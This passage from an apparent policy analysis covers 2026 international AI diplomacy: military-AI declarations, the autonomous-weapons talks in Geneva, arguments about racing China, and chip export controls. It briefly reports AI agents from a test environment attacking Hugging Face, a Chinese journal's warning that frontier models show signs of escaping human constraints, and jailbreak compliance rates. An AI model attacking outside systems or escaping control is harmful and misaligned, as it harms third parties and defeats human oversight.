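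Two months after China's refusal, Xi Jinping and President Biden jointly affirmed that humans should make decisions to use nuclear weapons. China had therefore agreed with its main rival on a principle very similar to one it had declined at a conference of American allies, so its refusal does not show that it wanted machines to control nuclear weapons. China may have preferred a direct commitment from the United States, or simply a statement it had helped to write.

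Support fell sharply at the third conference, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed its declaration on military AI by the end, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). RSIS counted 40 endorsements three weeks later, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has since grown to 45 countries, which do not include the United States or China.

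| Conference | Strongest commitment | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Safeguards and human oversight | More than 50, or about 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Human responsibility, with testing, legal reviews and audit trails | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

The 2026 REAIM text is longer and more practical than the earlier ones. Under its voluntary measures, states would assess risks before using a system, review new weapons for legality, keep records that investigators can follow after an incident, and name an official responsible for military AI. They would also exchange information, but only where their security permits, and arrange visits to facilities and ways to communicate in a crisis.

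Yasmin Afina of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some countries were uncomfortable with the more concrete policies even though none were binding. Delegates also said that poor relations between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitant to sign any joint agreement. RSIS cites the dispute over Greenland in particular. A country that declined to sign to avoid irritating Washington or Brussels may not have been worried about falling behind in military AI.

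Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. If he is right, the visits and exchanges proposed in A Coruña will not help much. They build trust, which helps in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting even if it trusts the others to cooperate.

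The text also leaves out human control of nuclear weapons. An international commission set up after the first conference had recommended a legally binding agreement on it. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they use their arsenals, and notes that in 2025 they all voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. But the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had endorsed the promise of human control in Seoul the year before. They seem to have been willing to state the principle as long as it was not legally binding.

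### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Only the talks on autonomous weapons came close to producing binding rules. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers.

In 2023 the CCW parties told a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that American and Russian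 opposition was already making diplomats doubt the autonomous weapons talks would succeed.

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on AI weapons in 2027, to produce a draft protocol that year. The proposal did not specify any prohibitions (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Fifty countries, including France, Germany and Italy, then called for a strict mandate to negotiate. On October 29 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to move on to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

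The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so one objection can block a text even when a majority of that size supports it. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28 percent. Real governments influence each other, so this figure is only an illustration, but it helps explain why the CCW's last new protocol dates from 2003.

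The conference met in Geneva from November 16. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Løvold's newsletter belongs to a group that campaigns for a treaty.

| Stage | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
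| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and its delegation said it had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The conference adopted the last version. The experts have until 2028 to produce something whose legal force is undecided, and any party can still block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

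Campaigners blame both Russia and the United States. The evidence against Russia is stronger, since Løvold himself says Russia refused the key words, and ABC News reports that advocacy groups complained mostly about Russia. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, says that the United States did work to soften the text and wanted to leave controls to each state, in line with the existing laws of war. It is unknown whether the United States would have blocked a binding mandate by itself, because Russia's refusal meant that it never had to.

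### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

The United Nations has also tried to give every country a role in AI governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise research on AI's risks and benefits, and the dialogue is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the dialogue cannot make binding decisions.

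The United States opposed them anyway. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the administration rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate.

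The American objection to the panel makes more sense as a precaution, since a panel that writes summaries cannot slow an American developer. A body that starts by describing risks may later gain the standing to recommend limits, and the United States would have only one of 193 votes on how to respond. Most of the other countries were attracted by having an equal vote. China, which has few allies among the countries leading AI development but good relations with many developing countries, also prefers to discuss AI at the UN.

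### What other states want from an agreement

Most governments at these meetings have no frontier developer in their country. An agreement to slow down would delay their access to better models and reduce investment somewhat, but they have no lead to protect, so they sign or refuse for other reasons.

The European Union signed at all four AI summits. It has a particular reason to want others to accept limits, because the AI Act already imposes duties on companies that sell AI in Europe. Similar rules elsewhere would put the same burden on European companies' competitors. The rest of the world has not adopted them, and the EU has responded partly by lightening its own rules. In the week of the Paris summit, the European Commission announced plans to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment and dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In November 2025 it proposed postponing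 the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, citing competitiveness and unfinished technical standards. Both reasons are probably genuine, but the Commission had shown much less concern about burdens on companies before European leaders began to worry about falling behind.

The Union takes a different position on weapons. The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. In Geneva, EU members such as Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the strongest supporters of a treaty. France and Germany also called for a strict mandate, despite their large arms industries. The rule they wanted would also bind Russia, so their commitment was conditional and required little of them as long as Russia was likely to refuse.

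Britain has tried to gain influence by being useful to the countries that lead in AI. It hosted the Bletchley summit, included China despite criticism at home, and set up a government institute that tests American companies' models. That institute depends on the companies' cooperation and, increasingly, on Washington's goodwill. Three days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The new name was closer to the new American vocabulary and matched Britain's complaint that the Paris text neglected security. On weapons, Britain endorsed all three REAIM texts but did not join the 50 countries that wanted a strict mandate in Geneva. It has argued that existing law is sufficient.

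*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as India's bid to be a counterweight to the United States and China, and as a decisive shift from hazards to spreading AI's benefits. An emphasis on risk would have given the most influence to the countries that build frontier models. By emphasising access, India could speak for the much larger number of countries that only use them. It could also attract investment, and the summit brought in large pledges. During the same week, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supplies of chips and minerals, which suggests that India was willing to take sides when it benefited, even while seeking to be a counterweight.

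Smaller states had asked for access from the start. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley declaration, which promised to help developing countries build AI capacity, and Egypt and Oman signed in New Delhi. A bargain may be possible, since states in the model by Roussel and colleagues are more willing to pause if the winner shares the gains. But the governments in New Delhi promised wider access without asking for restraint in return, and the states that most need access are not the ones that are racing.

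Some leaders want these states to act together. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies). RSIS thinks that middle powers could keep REAIM going without the United States or China, but only if they stop writing outcome documents and implement the existing ones. Løvold argues that countries serious about autonomous weapons will now have to pursue a treaty outside the CCW.

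States have negotiated a weapons ban outside the CCW before. After the CCW failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada started separate talks that led to a ban in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. Most of the world joined, and many countries destroyed their stockpiles. The ban lasted for decades among countries that did not expect an invasion, but in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they were leaving the treaty because of the Russian threat. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face the same problem sooner, because armies have already seen in Ukraine how useful drones are.

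Middle powers have some leverage over AI through Dutch chip-making machines, Taiwanese chips and access to the EU's market. By using these together, they could put real pressure on the leading countries. None of these governments has offered to do so, and each would risk retaliation from a power it depends on for defence or trade.

### Why states sign or refuse

The evidence is mixed on whether states simply sign whatever requires little of them. The New Delhi declaration fits this explanation, since it required nothing and almost everyone signed it. So does the fate of the word "negotiate" in Geneva. The Paris statement doesn't fit, because the United States refused to sign it even though it was voluntary, applied only to civil uses and produced an energy observatory. Nor does A Coruña, where fewer countries endorsed a voluntary text than had endorsed the nuclear promise in Seoul. The explanation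 could still hold if it included political drawbacks, such as annoying an ally or seeming to approve of European regulation. But unless someone can estimate those drawbacks beforehand, any refusal will seem to confirm it.

Another possible explanation is that countries in the lead refuse limits that laggards accept, because a limit takes more from whoever is ahead. The American votes against the UN panel and against negotiations on autonomous weapons fit this explanation, and Vance said that the United States meant to protect its lead. But in 2024, when the United States was further ahead of China than it is now, it signed the ministerial statement on severe risks and endorsed the nuclear promise, and China did neither. Russia's behavior in Geneva does not fit well either, because Russia was the most determined opponent there despite being far behind in frontier AI. Russia does have a large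 arms industry and several years of experience with drones in Ukraine, so it could reasonably be called a leader in the weapons at issue, but then whether a country leads or lags has to be judged separately for each technology.

Domestic politics may matter more than rivalry. The best evidence is the American record on REAIM. The Biden administration endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts and the Trump administration refused the 2026 one, although competition with China was intense throughout. The United States also signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden and refused in Paris under Trump. Yet Trump's government signed in New Delhi after refusing in Paris, as did Keir Starmer's in Britain, so a change of government can't explain those reversals. American opposition to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons also predates Trump's second term, since Biden's diplomats preferred a voluntary code of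 conduct. The clearest counterexample is China, which endorsed the REAIM text in 2023 and declined the next one 19 months later under the same leader. The new text mentioned nuclear weapons, and China's view of the countries asking it to sign may also have changed.

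## The argument that slowing down would let China win

Rivalry explains only part of what governments signed and refused abroad, but American officials and companies rely on it heavily when they explain why the United States cannot slow down at home. Their argument has four premises:

1. China will not slow down.
2. China is close enough to overtake the United States if American developers slow down.
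3. A Chinese lead would do grave and lasting harm.
4. That harm outweighs the danger of racing.

### Versions of the argument

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument on September 8, 2026, at an event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart. "We can't pause," Axios quotes him as saying. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also reports his claim that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. He already held this view in June, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

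A week after Bessent's remarks, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Johnson's second claim does not follow from the first, because a fast rival is a reason to avoid a long halt but hardly a reason to avoid a week-long audit.

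The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains a milder version of the argument. It describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists some of the plan's measures, including support for open models, exports of complete American AI systems to allies, and stronger enforcement of chip controls. A country could probably win a contest for markets and standards while spending a few extra weeks on safety tests, so the plan's version rules out much less than Bessent's.

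Companies and both parties in Congress had used similar language before. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing where Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed down was "absolutely correct", although he then looked for a way around it.

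### Whether China is racing for the same goal

Beijing dismissed the American calls for pacing in September 2026, but its position may not be permanent. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer attributes the reaction mainly to geopolitics and thinks it could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Chinese leaders clearly want a strong AI industry. In 2018, Xi Jinping ordered the country to take the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025, he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, to "face up to the gap" with other countries, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), written Senate testimony by Anthropic's head of national security. Neither statement commits China to building superintelligence. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*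 (2026) acknowledges that much of China's AI policy concerns using AI in factories, robots and government offices. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared.

Some Chinese companies do share the American goal. DeepSeek says it aims to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company aims to build artificial superintelligence. A government that mostly wants useful robots may still let these companies race, or may pay for some of their computing power.

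The evidence therefore supports the premise that China will keep building stronger models as long as America does, which is narrower than Bessent's premise. It does not show that China would refuse a limit that also bound the United States. Bessent's only stated reason for not pausing was that the Chinese won't, but a Chinese official could read his remark as proof that Americans will never pause.

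Such statements could help produce the race they describe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted, even if it is not racing now. In the stag hunt described earlier, a side benefits from holding back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. China would therefore hold back if it saw a 60 percent chance of American restraint, but would race if speeches in Washington lowered its estimate to 30 percent. China's decision to race would then seem to confirm the speeches.

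But American speeches cannot be the whole cause. In 2017, long before most American politicians paid attention to AI, China announced that it meant to lead the world in it by 2030.

A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, asks why Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis could not approach China's leader about a mutual pause. The four could not commit their own government to one, so approaching him would settle little. But the Trump administration has not offered China a mutual pause either, so nobody has tested whether China would refuse an official offer.

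### How large the American lead is

The usual way to measure the lead is to take the best Chinese model, find the first American model that was equally capable, and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI did this with an index that combines many benchmarks. It reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from 4 to 14 months. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. The same month, Anthropic estimated a gap of "at least several months" but gave no method.

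Epoch AI's figure is an average over three years of releases, while CAISI's comes from testing a single model. The choice of tests also affects the results, because developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, making it look closer to the frontier than it would on tests they haven't seen.

Release dates can also misstate a lead. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while a Chinese company finishes an equal one in November and releases it in December. The lead measured by release dates is seven months, but the American company finished its model ten months earlier. A lead in months is also a poor measure of the gap in capability unless the speed of progress is known, because an eight-month lead represents twice as much improvement when models are improving twice as fast.

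A lag of seven or eight months does not mean that China is about to overtake the United States. The main American advantage is computing power. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. China has the advantage in electricity. Chhabra writes that it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States.

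Chinese developers also gain from American research through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. It thinks the laboratories stay so close to the frontier because of distillation, smuggled chips and data centres rented abroad.

This is a problem for the second premise. If Chinese progress depends on copying American models, Chinese developers would slow down when American ones did, and the United States might be able to slow AI development worldwide without a treaty. The essay *America First* makes this argument but calls it speculation, because nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones. The argument is probably partly right, but Chinese teams have also invented techniques that American laboratories now use, so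 they would not stop when they ran out of models to copy.

*America First* also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases while advancing faster in-house, which would leave imitators with less to copy. That might preserve the lead, but it would do little for safety, because a model can cause harm without being released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's test environment.

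### What a Chinese lead would do

Amodei fears a Chinese lead for two reasons. He expects Chinese projects to run risks of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoid disaster, he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic adds that AI could make repression cheaper by replacing the people who now carry out surveillance and censorship.

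Some evidence supports the first concern. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures concern misuse and published testing, so they are weaker evidence about whether a Chinese developer would lose control of its AI.

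The military claim goes back at least to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that the leading country could build weapons and robot factories so quickly that its rivals would have no defence, and that its lead could be decisive even without miraculous inventions.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei does not explain what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has better drones or more robots in its factories. A lead matters militarily if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as disable the other's weapons with a cyberattack, but not if it is only a slightly higher benchmark score that the other side matches two months later. Bauschard also points out that drones require minerals, factories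 and trained soldiers as well as software.

This last point can support either side. Chhabra says that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice as large as America's, and that its shipbuilding capacity is over 200 times as large. A country with fewer factories may need better AI to keep up, so a small Chinese lead in models could matter more than an American lead of the same size.

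It is harder to show that the harm would last. Anthropic itself dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and the company expects a continuing contest. In such a contest, a country that falls two months behind can catch up, as Chinese developers have repeatedly done. The harm would be permanent only if the leader could use its advantage to stop others from catching up, perhaps because its AI was improving itself much faster than theirs.

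### Whether the race defeats its own purpose

The fourth premise compares the danger of losing control of AI with the danger of a Chinese lead. Suppose a slowdown lowers the chance of losing control from 10 to 7 percent but raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 10 to 25 percent. Because the second change is five times as large as the first, the slowdown is worthwhile only if losing control is more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. If America is so far ahead that the same slowdown raises the chance of a Chinese lead only to 11 percent, it is worthwhile if losing control is more than a third as bad. The harm from a Chinese lead should also include the chance that China loses control of its own AI.

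Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. States would race because they believe superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, but the prospect of that advantage would also give a rival that was about to lose reason to attack or sabotage the leader first. A system that powerful would also be hard to control, and the race would leave little time to learn how. Even winning would put enormous power in the hands of a few people, which could destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

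Bauschard finds a similar contradiction in Amodei's September essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats Chinese AI as a weapon that the Chinese state would control. Bauschard also cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that China might move against Taiwan or American interests if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

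A supporter of racing can avoid the contradiction by expecting less from AI. If AI brings only ordinary economic and military gains, the race is unlikely to provoke a war or end in a loss of control. But a Chinese lead would then be tolerable too, and would hardly justify skipping safety work. The argument for racing is most consistent for someone who believes that AI will be powerful enough to decide a war and that a developer in a hurry could still control it. Both could be true, but the incidents of 2026 make it harder to believe that a hurried developer could keep control.

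### How much slowing a lead allows

Amodei accepts that America should stay ahead, so he argued in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In the earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he had imagined that America had a two-year lead and would spend six months of it making its systems safe, which would leave it 18 months ahead.

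The arithmetic is simple. Measure speed so that 1 is the normal pace of both sides. If *L* is the lead in months, *s* is the leader's reduced speed and *r* is the rival's speed, the lead lasts

*L*/(*r* − *s*) months.

With an eight-month lead and a rival at full speed, halving one's own pace gives 8/(1 − 0.5), or 16 months.

| Leader's pace | Months until the lead is gone | Progress made, in months at normal pace | Extra time for safety work |
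|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 8 | 0 | 8 months |
| Half | 16 | 8 | 8 months |
| Three-quarters | 32 | 24 | 8 months |

An eight-month lead gives the leader eight months of extra time, however it spreads the slowdown. If the leader wants to keep two months of that lead, it can use only six, which would last a year at half pace.

Copying and theft could use up the lead sooner. If more distillation raised the rival's speed by a quarter, to 1.25, the lead would last under 11 months at half pace instead of 16. Theft of model weights would shorten the lead more suddenly. After six months at half pace, the leader would still be five months ahead, but a rival that stole its best model then would draw almost level as soon as it could run the model, and the leader would lose all its remaining time for caution. Tighter security is therefore worth more to a company that intends to slow down than to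 one that intends to race.

But if half of the rival's normal speed came from copying, halving the leader's pace would cut the rival's speed to 0.75, and the lead would last 32 months. Copying can shorten or lengthen the available time, depending on whether the rival still has existing models to copy or has to wait for new ones.

By these figures, the United States would probably keep its lead despite the delays that American companies and legislators were discussing in late 2026. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects of the waiting period Amodei proposed in November. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic also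 decided to postpone a training run by six weeks, which would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. The estimates are very uncertain, but all the delays are shorter than an eight-month lead.

A lead of seven or eight months looks much too short for a larger slowdown. It is shorter than even the one or two extra years that Amodei wants for safety research. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States therefore probably needs an agreement with China. The size of the lead thus matters more when choosing between a modest slowdown and a long one than when choosing between racing and a modest slowdown.

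### Chip controls as a way to buy time

The other way to gain time is to slow the rival. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, and that accelerating leaves less time for care. He therefore favours export controls on chips, though he admitted that the plan might be futile. In the formula above, an eight-month lead lasts 16 months if America develops at half pace. It would last 32 months if controls cut China's speed to 0.75, and indefinitely if they cut it to 0.5. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as long as Amodei wants for safety research.

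The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable, but also encouraged Chinese developers to do more with less computing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Anthropic argues that efficient methods cannot make up for a shortage of chips for long, because finding them takes many experiments that also need chips.

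The export controls do not fully block China's access to advanced chips. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing such chips to China. Anthropic also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This is legal because the law covers chip sales but not remote access. Amodei expected the controls to stop a company from getting a million chips, but not tens of thousands, so they should matter more as training runs grow.

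The Trump administration has also loosened the controls. It reversed its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports that President Trump announced that December that Nvidia and others could sell more powerful chips to China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review exports of H200-class chips case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. An opinion article in The Washington Times reports that companies had still not completed any sales months later, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed partly on Chinese policy.

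The administration cites China as a reason not to pause, yet it has offered to sell China chips, the resource China lacks most. Nvidia argues that banning such sales creates customers for Huawei. Amodei agrees that Chinese chipmakers will probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he thinks the critical period will be over by 2030. Someone who believes, as Bessent does, that nothing else will matter if China pulls ahead should find Amodei's position more persuasive than Nvidia's.

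### Whether controls prevent an agreement or help to get one

Chip controls may lengthen America's lead while making China less willing to slow down. Amodei's September essay asked for both a slowdown and tougher controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted technological hegemony, and that the policy commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, so it would profit from the restrictions it recommends. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese companies risk both conflict and the loss of any progress towards a global safety framework.

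China can retaliate, too. The Asia Society, an American policy institute, describes how China's restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage. Bauschard warns that a very large American lead might also frighten China into acting before the gap grew wider. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks that companies and governments are most likely to neglect safety when they are closely matched. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports Anthropic on the leader's behaviour, since a team that is further ahead can take more precautions, but in that model the team that is behind cannot attack.

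Supporters reply that controls give China a reason to negotiate. Anthropic thinks talks on safety will go best when America has a large advantage. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want to use "the threat of throttling" to persuade China to accept a deal that slows both sides. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) puts more weight on fear of the technology itself and wants to make China "properly scared".

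Export controls are useful in a negotiation only if the United States is willing to relax them. If Washington means to keep them whatever China does, China has reason to assume the worst about any agreement. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which keeps the American lead but gives China little reason to accept a limit. The H20 decision shows that the United States can trade controls away. Rhodium Group, a research firm, reports that the administration described the reversal as a bargaining chip, but Rhodium also considers it a sign of how much pressure China could apply through mineral licences and investigations of American companies. The two countries were bargaining over trade, not the pace of AI.

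Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. This would test Bessent's premise, but under the formula, six months of failed talks during a full stop would use up six months of an eight-month lead.

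## China's position and the US–China talks of 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has claimed that China will not pause AI development. The Chinese government has published a good deal on AI governance since 2023, but has not offered to slow down in any of its main documents. In 2026, Xi Jinping discussed AI with President Trump at three meetings, which produced a plan for regular talks, a channel for reporting incidents and several spoken assurances.

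### What China proposes to other countries

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The initiative calls for testing AI systems, classifying them by risk, managing the riskier ones more strictly, and always keeping AI under human control. It claims an equal right to develop AI for every country, whatever its size or political system. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology.

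In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States.

Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan on global AI governance in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI Action Plan. Most of the Chinese plan's 13 points concern access to resources such as infrastructure, data, open-source software and training for developing countries. Under the point on safety, countries should assess risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably headquartered in Shanghai, but did not suggest that it inspect developers or stop a model.

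### Rules and pledges at home

Chinese developers already face a legal check that American ones do not. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to register the service and, if it could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment. Under technical guidance from 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. Many of the forbidden subjects are political, and the rules do not apply to models that a company only develops or uses internally. The rules therefore do little to prevent loss of control, but they have accustomed developers to waiting for official approval before a launch.

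In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and support safety research. These promises resemble the White House commitments of 2023 and, unlike the Seoul pledge, do not specify when a company would stop a model. They were progress for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed at Seoul, but foreign rivals could verify little of what was promised.

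On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could apply to training and internal use, which the 2023 rules do not cover. But the government put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and dropped it in 2025, so the announcement is weak evidence that a strict law is close.

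The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, published an essay with a stronger warning. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement by AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Party officials learn from *Qiushi* which ideas are acceptable, so they can now raise this danger with less risk to their careers, but the essay does not commit the government to anything.

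### Concern, influence or delay

Foreign observers can read this record as a sign that China's leaders worry about losing control of AI, want influence over countries that have no frontier developer, or hope to slow the United States.

Texts written for officials at home are the best evidence of concern, because they do little for China's standing abroad. In his April 2025 speech telling the Politburo to face up to China's technological gap, Xi also spoke of unprecedented risks and asked for early warning and emergency response. A government safety framework from September 2025 lists preventing loss of control among its principles. The *Qiushi* essay is similar, but its subject is global governance, so its editors may also have had China's diplomacy in mind. However, as far as outsiders know, the government has not stopped or delayed any Chinese developer's training because of such dangers.

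A wish for influence explains China's foreign proposals better than concern about dangerous models does. Xi announced the 2023 initiative to an audience of developing countries, the UN resolution offered them training, and the new organisation would be based in China. A government worried mainly about dangerous models would have started with the few countries that can build them. Still, a state can sincerely support a safety rule and want to host the body that writes it.

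There is much less evidence that China is using safety to slow the leader. A country with that aim would propose a limit that hurts the United States more, such as a cap on computing power per training run or a moratorium on the largest models. China has proposed neither, and it dismissed Dario Amodei's plan for pacing in September 2026. By complaining about chip controls, China is trying to speed up its own developers. As in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the state that is behind may be harder to persuade to slow down.

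Concern about AI's risks and a desire for influence together best explain China's conduct. A government with both motives would readily join talks about accidents but be much more reluctant to accept a limit on the pace of AI development, which is roughly what happened.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

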